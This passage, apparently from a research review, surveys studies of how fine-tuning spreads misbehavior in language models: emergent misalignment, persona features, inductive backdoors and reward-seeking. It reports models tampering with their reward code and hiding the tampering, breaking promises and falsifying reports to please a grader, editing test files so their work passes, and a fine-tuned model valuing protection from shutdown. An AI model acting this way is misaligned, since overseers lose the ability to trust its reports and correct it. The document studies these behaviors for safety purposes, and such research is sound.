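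Cheating can also spread to new tasks without any training on documents. Hu and colleagues point to research from 2024 in which models that had learned to exploit flaws in some tasks also exploited them in new ones. In those experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each question several times and was then trained on whichever answer scored highest under a flawed scoring rule. After 15 rounds on four sets of tasks, some of which rewarded agreeing with the user, it cheated 2.6 times as often on four sets it had not trained on. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a model on increasingly serious cheating, from echoing a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. When the model later had access to a version of its own training code, it tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%) and hid the tampering in 7 of them. A model trained only to be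 helpful never tried this in 100,000 trials. The earlier training on cheating therefore made tampering more likely, but it remained very rare even though the researchers had told the model that it was in training and had given it a private place to plan. Training the model afterwards not to be sycophantic made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it.

### Identities inferred from harmless answers

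Unlike Hu and colleagues, who told their models what Claude was like, Betley and colleagues gave models only clues in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They fine-tuned one model to give outdated names for bird species. When asked about other subjects, it then acted as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They fine-tuned another model to answer 90 personal questions with details that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each answer is harmless and none identifies him by itself, but the model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

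Memorization can't explain these results, because the training data contained nothing about telegraphs. The general idea that odd training makes a model odd can't explain them either, because the new behavior matched one particular period or person. In an even clearer case from the same paper, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the machine in the second *Terminator* film. When a prompt then set the year as 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the machine in the first film. Its training had demonstrated the opposite, so the model must have drawn on what it had already learned about the films rather than carrying a trained habit into a new setting. Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor. In an ordinary backdoor, training pairs a cue with a hidden behavior, but here the model inferred both.

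Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*) explain such results by comparing separate habits with a broad identity, much as this report earlier compared separate habits with a single goal. They put the facts in the prompts of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead of fine-tuning the models on them, and report that this alone can produce the broad change. If so, the model could already play the historical figure and needed the facts only to identify him.

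This may also explain why Imran and colleagues got mixed results with fictitious chatbots. Their model's only information about Axolotl came from the descriptions they fine-tuned it on, whereas any large model's training data includes a great deal about Hitler. An identity described at length in the training data supports many more predictions, so a few clues can strongly favor it. No one appears to have tested this directly by varying the amount of training text about an invented person while keeping the clues the same.

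Training a model to make a claim about its own nature can have a similar effect. *Consciousness Cluster* reports that GPT-4.1, after being fine-tuned to claim that it is conscious, showed a group of related preferences, roughly that its thinking has intrinsic value and deserves protection from shutdown, surveillance and manipulation. Two findings make it less likely that the model was simply imitating humans, who are conscious and value survival and privacy. The researchers wrote the training data to preserve the model's identity as an AI, and it always described itself as one when asked. They also trained a separate model to claim to be a conscious human, and it behaved somewhat differently, although a difference in some behaviors doesn't show that the two models had nothing in common.

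The model could have picked up its preference for avoiding shutdown along with the role, because much fiction portrays conscious machines that want to survive. The preference sounds more like a goal than a habit of using old bird names does, but under Marks and colleagues' definition, one would have to find the model acting on it across many kinds of task before attributing an objective to the model.

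### Opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research (which evaluates AI systems for deception) and OpenAI, developed a more direct test for a goal. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output. Like Marks and colleagues with R and R*, they look for reward-seeking in cases where the grader rewards something different from what the developers want.

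The method starts with two copies of a model. The first copy trains on synthetic documents according to which the grader prefers one option, say single quotation marks in Python code, and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. Both then do the same programming tasks, for which either style works equally well. If R is the rate of single quotes, the gap is

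R(grader prefers single, leadership prefers double) − R(grader prefers double, leadership prefers single).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Any tendency to use single quotes that both copies share cancels out. The researchers usually compute the gap in log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit.

The researchers included the second authority because simpler tests had failed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. A model could similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and follow the grader for the users' sake. When the two authorities have opposite preferences, a model can't please one by following the other.

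The researchers also limited the documents to what each authority wants and left out how AI models behave, so the model had no behavior to imitate. Marks and colleagues' documents did include such behavior.

If a prompt simply announces what a grader wants, a capable model may suspect a test. Teaching the preferences through documents avoids this problem too. In a transcript from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 suspects a test and then submits code in the users' preferred style. The test that Marks and colleagues ran with newly announced biases could fail in the same way on a model more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, making a reward-seeking model look as if it does not seek reward.

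To check that the measure worked, the researchers trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favored the authority it had been trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this mostly to the copy, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and this copy had learned its role least well. They may be right, but the measure still didn't always identify the authority a copy had been trained to please.

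The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run in the development of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against one another instead, so the later checkpoints had not just become better at learning from documents or more deferential to authority in general. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on one set of tasks about keeping a promise, but some comparisons on two other sets showed no clear increase.

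The researchers then replaced the coding styles with a more important choice. In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete the assignment only by using that tool. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task while leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
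|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing did not create the dishonesty. Most of the gap arose because the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty mostly kept its promise. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent to the model, which would explain why both lowered the early checkpoint's rate. But both late copies had read about honesty, so this can't explain the large difference between them, which shows that their honesty depended heavily on what they believed the grader rewards.

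Another check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to pass coding tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The documents about coding style never mentioned this trick, so a model that had learned only the trick should have responded to them no more than before. For one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had already judged reward hacking to be stronger in gpt-oss-120b. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found in 2025 that such training can also lead to emergent misalignment, but the increase measured here was specifically in following the grader.

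This experiment partly addresses the main worry about the reward-model study, because nobody set out to give the o3 checkpoints the goal of pleasing a grader. But the trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, so a small gap in another model might only mean that training on the documents had not worked. We also can't tell from the gap, or from exploitation rates, whether the reward-seeking is instrumental.

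### A known goal, an identity or a habit

The experiments differ most in what the model had to supply for itself.

| Experiment | What the training supplied | What the model supplied | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model biases (Marks and colleagues) | a described goal, with rewards for 47 ways of pursuing it | five further ways | goal or identity |
| Documents about a cheating Claude (Hu and colleagues) | Claude's supposed goal and conduct | ways to cheat on a given task | goal or identity |
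| Old bird names and harmless biography (Betley and colleagues) | scattered clues | the era or person, and how to act the part | identity |
| Claims of consciousness (*Consciousness Cluster*) | a claim about its own nature | preferences that go with it | identity |
| o3 checkpoints (Højmark and colleagues) | rewards for solving tasks, then beliefs about the grader | the aim of satisfying the grader | goal |
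| Cheating in 2024 (Anthropic and others) | rewards for simpler cheating | cheating on new tasks | habit or goal |

The o3 result is the best evidence for a goal, because the same checkpoint did opposite things when only its beliefs about who wanted what had changed, whereas a fixed habit would have stayed the same. One could also say that the model had taken on the identity of an AI that cares about its score, but that identity would consist largely of the goal, and a developer would face the same problem either way. A goal doesn't help explain the bird experiment, since the model couldn't be trying to live in the 19th century. The 2024 results could reflect either a goal or a general readiness to look for loopholes, because the researchers did not change what the models believed would be rewarded.

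How widely a behavior spreads doesn't reliably show whether a model has learned a habit, a persona or a goal. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, for a given pair of subjects, how often a trained persona's behavior appears in one predicts how often it appears in the other. Roughly the same relationship held across model families, sizes and common training settings, as long as training updated the whole network. A habit or a persona could spread this predictably without the model working out what would serve a goal. To detect a goal, researchers would have to change the model's beliefs about what would serve that goal and see whether the untrained behavior changes too.

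*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows that the same trained behavior can also spread more widely after a different earlier training step. The researchers first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a special opening prompt as it would under its default one. They then trained various target behaviors under the special prompt. In all nine conditions, the behaviors spread more widely than they did without the first step. That step made the character in the special prompt more like the model's usual one, but taught the model nothing about the target behaviors or any goal behind them.

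## The view that training shifts the model's character

A single goal is a poor explanation for untrained behaviors that share no purpose. In the best-known case, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw. When asked about topics unrelated to code, the model praised dictators, recommended crimes and said it wanted to harm people or take over the world.

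It did so only some of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate as 20% of answers on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, and 6% on a larger set of 48. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how broad the change was, because the researchers had registered those 48 questions in advance.

One model in this line of work put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party. A villain would praise a dictator, but doing so wouldn't help a model that aims to write insecure code, and it would do little for one that aims to gain power. Evans, one of the researchers on the study, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that the model is most likely playing a role.

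### Wrong advice in eight domains

Insecure code might have been a special case, so in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried training on bad advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each domain, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. The obviously wrong answers are often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contain more technical detail.

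The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on 44 of Betley and colleagues' questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, or how to make money quickly. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power did not count by itself. GPT-4o graded the answers by this definition, and the researchers read a sample of the worst answers from every model they called misaligned.

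Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct sets did not. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. The grader may account for some of this difference, because it excluded satirical answers as incoherent and the obviously wrong data produced more of them. Subtly wrong health advice had to make up only a quarter of the dataset to cause misalignment, whereas insecure code had to make up three quarters.

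Wang and colleagues tested whether training on bad advice merely undoes a model's safety training and reveals how the model would behave without it. They repeated the experiments on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing safety training.

The helpful-only model already gave some misaligned answers before fine-tuning, though. It scored 7%, and about half of those answers recommended suicide to people who had asked about an ordinary problem in their lives. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* also reports that some helpful-only models show emergent misalignment without being trained on bad advice. But the misconduct that Wang and colleagues saw before fine-tuning was limited to a few narrow areas, and after fine-tuning on wrong answers it appeared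 across the test.

### What a single number can teach

In all of these experiments, a model instructed to give wrong answers had written the training data. Fine-tuning may therefore have passed on the effect of that instruction along with the wrong facts. Marks and colleagues faced the same worry about their demonstrations of reward-model biases. Wang and colleagues addressed it by using reinforcement learning, in which o3-mini, a reasoning model, wrote its own answers about insecure code, health, law and car maintenance. A grader rewarded inaccurate answers in one set of runs and accurate ones in another. Misalignment grew during the runs that rewarded inaccuracy. Later versions of the model also became incoherent, so the researchers reported results for the last version with under 5% incoherent answers, and they still found significant misalignment in many of the domains.

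A reward is a single number, so it gives a model less information than a written demonstration, which specifies content, tone and attitude. If the grader only marked each answer right or wrong, it would supply at most one bit of information per answer, and that bit would have no connection with bank robbery or world domination. The model must therefore have got the content of its misaligned answers from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" because training draws on a representation the model already has.

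The argument is good evidence that the model could already give villainous answers before training, but weaker evidence that those answers belong to one character. The parts of the network that help produce wrong answers might also affect other behavior for unrelated reasons.

The private reasoning that o3-mini writes before it answers is more suggestive. The original model often wrote that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training that rewarded wrong answers, it sometimes wrote instead that it had a "bad boy persona", or called itself AntiGPT or DAN. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a character that users ask chatbots to play to get around their rules. Models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned such characters on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct ones.

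### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this idea into a general account of how training works. (Marks also led the reward-model bias experiment.) On this account, a model picks up its personas from the people, fictional characters and AI systems in the text it first learns to predict, and later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Before that training, the model has many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. It may be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, a prompt *x* with a reply *y*, then serves as evidence. Hypotheses that predicted *y* gain weight and hypotheses that predicted something else lose it:

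P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(y₁ | x₁, character) × P(y₂ | x₂, character) × …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that some code is initially 10,000 times as likely to come from an honest programmer as from a saboteur, and that honest programmers leave a serious flaw in 1% of their programs while saboteurs do so in 90%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 90. After one, an honest programmer is still about 111 times as likely as a saboteur. After three, a saboteur is about 73 times as likely as an honest programmer, and the model should now predict whatever else saboteurs tend to say and do. Correct programs would shift the odds back toward an honest programmer, which fits the finding that a small share of bad code in a dataset is not enough to cause broad misalignment.

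Real training is much slower than this, as the datasets of 6,000 examples suggest. Marks, Lindsey and Olah think the strictest version of the idea, in which fine-tuning only reweights a model's existing predictions, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. On their account, training leaves a spread of possible characters rather than one consistent Assistant, and the conversation helps determine which appears. This could explain why a misaligned model still answers most questions normally.

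Marks, Lindsey and Olah predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Someone who slips flaws into code might be malicious, enjoy subverting users or just be sarcastic, so training on such code should make all of these traits more likely. Writing flawed code when explicitly asked to shows no malice, and they report that adding such a request to the prompts prevents the broad misalignment.

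The goal view instead predicts untrained behaviors that would help the model achieve its goal. The two views make different predictions when a behavior is typical of a character but useless for any plausible goal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about hiding a secret goal and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in stories about AI takeover. A model that took its idea of a scheming AI from such stories would be expected to give this answer.

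The views also overlap, because characters have goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah list goals among the traits of the Assistant, so they could describe the Haiku model that exploited reward-model biases as simulating the score-chasing AI in its documents. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a large body of text contains so many characters that researchers can find one to fit almost any result afterwards. The view would be much better supported if they could identify the character inside the network, without relying on the behavior it is supposed to explain.

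Researchers also don't know whether the character accounts for everything a model does. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message offering it a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it landed tails. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over many variants of this test, the same model before its assistant training typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities. The coin result is part of the user's message, so the training had affected more than how the Assistant speaks. Marks, Lindsey and Olah don't think this settles whether the model has aims of its own beyond the character's.

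### Finding the character inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for the character with a sparse autoencoder that splits activity in GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They trained this tool on the model's activity as it read ordinary text, before any training as an assistant, in the hope of finding concepts that the later fine-tuning had drawn on. Their search had four steps:

1. They ran the 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and recorded how much each feature's average activity changed.
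2. They averaged the changes over nine misaligned models, ranked the features by how much they had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these in turn, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity at every word. They kept the 10 features that caused the most misalignment while at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, and confirmed that subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.
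4. They read the texts that activated each of the 10 most strongly, to find out what it represented.

The strongest of the 10 was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as soldiers joking about their wartime exploits, and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Across the training domains the researchers compared, its activity alone distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one.

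Wang and colleagues selected the 10 features for their effect on misalignment, so that effect is no surprise. The texts associated with the features are more informative, because the researchers did not examine them until the end of the search. The search could have found features for computer security or medicine, but it found the toxic persona and several kinds of sarcasm, including one feature for satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that simulating such a character makes the wrong answers in the training data more probable, so training strengthens the character, including its other habits.

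Each model seems to have ended up with its own blend of characters, rather than simply switching from assistant to villain. No model's pattern of misconduct matched the pattern produced by steering with any single feature. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in a feature for understatement.

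Wang and colleagues also examined models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. These models scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions, but most of their scores for deception, made-up facts and removing safety checks rose substantially. This roughly fits a character that cheats but isn't broadly malicious. However, the toxic persona feature also rose in the GPT-4o version, although less than in the models trained on bad advice. The feature also rose when only 5% of a dataset was malicious, before any misalignment showed up on the test. It may therefore be useful as an early warning, but it can be active without the behavior it is named for.

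In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Dupré la Tour used the same method on the 1,000 features that training on bad advice had weakened most. Many of the important ones involved answering questions and giving advice. The feature that weakened most is normally most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and on web text with the neutral, explanatory tone of ChatGPT. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, and under 1% of answers were incoherent.

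By contrast, weakening such features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. Dupré la Tour concludes that the toxic and sarcastic features drive misalignment while the assistant features protect against it, and he speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one. If so, either weakening the new character or restoring the old one can correct a misaligned model, which may help explain emergent re-alignment.

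### Tracing the features to web text

Most of this evidence came from one company's model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of its answers misaligned. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker.

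They then steered with about 30 features per model, chosen by their descriptions. Only a fifth of these caused misalignment, but some had large effects. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, a feature that responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant made 62% of answers misaligned, against at most 35% after fine-tuning. As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features per model, drawn from those that fine-tuning had shifted most. In the three models for which they report averages, the random features produced misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers, and the selected ones in 2% to 5%. But a feature's rise during fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked for steering, so the features that changed most are not necessarily the ones responsible for the misalignment.

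To investigate what kind of writing these features come from, Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic blog posts on politics. They used these documents as a substitute for the models' training data, which is secret, and a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah cite more direct evidence from Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's original training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect.

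Training on the villain documents mostly did not bring out the character, which may be surprising if the documents carry it. Vetter and colleagues turned the documents into replies by having a model write a suitable prompt for each one and remove the web formatting. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, produced misalignment rates of 10% to 11%, with at most a tenth of the answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents had a smaller effect, so the subject matter contributed too.

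The persona selection model could have predicted this failure, even though it seems to count against the persona view. A character who posts a description of a villain is usually a fan or a blogger, so the reply is little evidence that the Assistant is a villain, while advice written in a villain's voice is much better evidence. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role. They can't rule out that something about the phrasing of machine-written text is responsible, and they propose testing this with questions and answers written by people.

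Wang and colleagues got a related result when they trained models on real human errors, including insecure code from public repositories and wrong math solutions. After they excluded incoherent models, under 1% of answers were misaligned, and activation of the toxic persona feature hardly rose. This also fits the view that training shifts the model's character, since honest mistakes suggest a fallible person rather than a malicious one. But it means that nearly all of the positive evidence from supervised fine-tuning depends on deliberately wrong text written by a model, and developers would like to know whether ordinary flawed data carries the same risk.

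### Blocking the character during training

Nadaf tested whether a model needs such a structure to become misaligned. He ran Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from how the speaker was described. From many such differences he extracted four directions for each of four subjects, in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

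He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations throughout. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more misalignment than he could explain by combining separately trained models or by the variety of the data. The persona view would predict this, since someone who gives bad advice on everything is more likely to be malicious than someone who is only wrong about medicine.

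The blocked model did not learn the narrow bad advice either, so blocking may have stopped it from learning the advice at all, rather than only stopping the advice from affecting its other behavior. Nadaf also measured how strongly the first step of training pushed the model toward misaligned answers, and found that insecure code pushed it less than ordinary friendly chat did. The structure matters in this model, but that early push is not specific to bad data. Because he extracted the directions from a model that had already had assistant training, they might not come from the original text.

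In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for a common cause by comparing separately fine-tuned models part by part. They fine-tuned three copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by how far each moved the model's activity toward misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas random, independent rankings would have about 0.001 in common on average. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those the heads would have had before fine-tuning.

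| Fine-tuned on bad advice about | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Answers did not become less coherent. The three shared heads kept most or all of their effect on which answers a model preferred when they were swapped between models. But the final test used only nine questions. The medical model also kept more than half of its misalignment, so other components must contribute.

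### How training method and model size matter

If fine-tuning selects a character that already exists, the training method should affect how easily it does so. Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made the helpful-only model and the ordinary one about equally misaligned, but reinforcement learning made the helpful-only model substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. They suspect that the starting model matters more when it learns from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. If a model already gives malicious answers now and then, the reward can strengthen them.

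The effect of model size is harder to assess. Wang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues (2025), who studied emergent misalignment in models as small as half a billion parameters and reached a rate of 40% in a 14-billion-parameter model. Among Vetter and colleagues' models, the largest had the most powerful persona feature, with 62% misaligned answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model had the least powerful, with 16%. But Gemma 2 and Llama, which are close in size at 9 and 8 billion parameters, reached 35% and 25%. These models come from different companies, and the researchers used a different sparse autoencoder for each, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

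The open-model studies also share a training method that may favor the persona view. Vetter and colleagues, Nadaf, and Haseeb and Tahir all studied models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. An adapter has less capacity to learn something new than full fine-tuning does, so one would expect it to reuse what the model already has. Repeating the searches for persona features and shared heads after full fine-tuning would show how much of the reuse comes from the method.

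## The view that broad shifts are uneven, avoidable or a loss of coherence

Even if a model contains a character that can produce broad misalignment, developers need to know how often fine-tuning brings it out and whether they could train the narrow behavior without it. Skeptics argue that broad misalignment is rarer and more uneven than the best-known results suggest, and that careful training prevents much of it. Some also think the affected models have become worse at playing any character, rather than taken on a bad one.

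To refute the character view, skeptics would have to show that the untrained behaviors don't follow the character that the data suggest, and to refute the goal view, that these behaviors don't depend on what would serve the goal. Showing that misalignment is rare or uneven would not refute the character view, because a character might be hard to bring out or appear only in some conversations.

### How often it appears, and in which models

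Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and self-preservation. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence was about what the model would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. The DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

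Any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. They made this comparison with two random seeds per model, which vary the random choices made during training. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it on both seeds. Three showed it on one seed, six showed it on neither, and one had results for only one seed.

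The figure of 2 in 12 depends on a strict cutoff. Llama 3.1 70B narrowly missed it on one seed (p = 0.051, where the cutoff was 0.05). DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 1.34 points on the seed that didn't count, though a gap of 1.02 points was enough for Qwen3-235B. The results still show that training on insecure code affects open models unreliably. But when the researchers used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned by the same test. Some of this is hardly a spread to new subjects, because several of the test sentences concern human safety, as medical advice does. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, only 7 of the 12 got worse.

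Larger models were more susceptible. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This makes the low count much less reassuring, because most of the unaffected models were small. If the trend continues, the models developers care about most would be among the most affected. The trend would also fit the character view, since a larger model has presumably learned its characters in more detail.

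Extrapolating from so few models is risky, though. Schreiber and Goldstein say that models above 200 billion parameters drive the insecure-code correlation, and that differences between model families may explain part of it. There might be a threshold around that size, with no further increase beyond it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight other open models, and the worst affected had only 14 billion parameters. But the largest model in that study had 70 billion, so it could not test for a threshold at 200 billion.

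DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the largest effect, may also be a special case. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned it on insecure code too, with different settings, but excluded it from their main analysis because it answered most questions with code. They could score only 18 of its 240 answers. Training on secure code also badly damaged its coherence, which suggests that the model is unusually sensitive to any fine-tuning.

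### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein's main argument is that models learn most of the insecure-coding skill before their alignment drops significantly. They saved copies of each model over 40 steps of training on insecure code, and looked for the last copy that did not score significantly worse on alignment than its secure-code counterpart. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, this was the copy from step 8, which had already learned 93% of the skill. The model's alignment fell sharply after that. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe copy had learned 93% of the skill on average, though in two of them it had learned only 75% and 87%.

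Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that broad misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide copies of the model from partway through training, so for GPT-4o they reduced the learning rate (the size of each training step) to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment while preserving 97.7% of the skill.

Broad misalignment can appear late in training even if the character view is right. Training may gradually make a malicious character more likely, so that the model learns to write flawed programs before the character appears elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature rises early, which fits this explanation. Early stopping would be better evidence against the character view if the stopped models showed no sign of the character even when prompted for it.

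Schreiber and Goldstein ran nearly this test on their two consistently affected models, using instructions meant to bring out hidden misalignment. Some instructions told the model to be evil or malicious, and others referred to secure or insecure code.

| Model and instruction | Secure code | Insecure code, stopped early | Insecure code, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, evil | 36% misaligned | 45% | 74% |
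| Qwen3-235B, malicious, evil or insecure code | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

The stopped DeepSeek model was much closer to the secure-code version than to the fully trained one. The stopped Qwen model, however, was almost as misaligned as the fully trained one, so stopping early had mostly hidden the change. The researchers also distinguish between reducing misalignment and hiding it. A model that shows no significant misalignment on the ordinary test can therefore still be unsafe.

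Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report a result that seems to conflict with the case for early stopping. They asked whether a model could learn bad advice equally well while staying better aligned. They measured learning by training loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the replies in its training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate changed over the run, and looked for pairs of runs in which the better-aligned one also had the lower loss.

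On a set of 24 questions, the largest such advantage was about 17 points out of 100. On sets of 200 and 320 questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points, so the initial advantage was mostly noise. Runs with lower loss generally gave more misaligned answers.

Both findings can be true. Early stopping ends training while the loss is still higher, so it doesn't produce the kind of run that Zhang and colleagues failed to find. A model might write insecure code reliably before it has matched the finer details of its examples, and further training would then lower the loss without adding much skill. Training past that point could account for much of the misalignment. Zhang and colleagues tried only one model and one dataset in this experiment, and they did not separately test how well the model had learned to give bad financial advice.

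The medical results fit this explanation. For medical advice, Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress by loss instead of skill, and the last safe copy came after only 39% of the total fall in loss on average. No model stayed aligned through 90% of it. They attribute the difference from insecure code to the overlap between medical harm and their test sentences. That may be right, but the 93% and the 39% measure different things, so the contrast is hard to interpret. Early stopping did better at protecting truthfulness after medical training. It worked at 90% of the fall in loss or later for four of the seven affected models. (The researchers count this as four of six, leaving out a model with no safe copy.)

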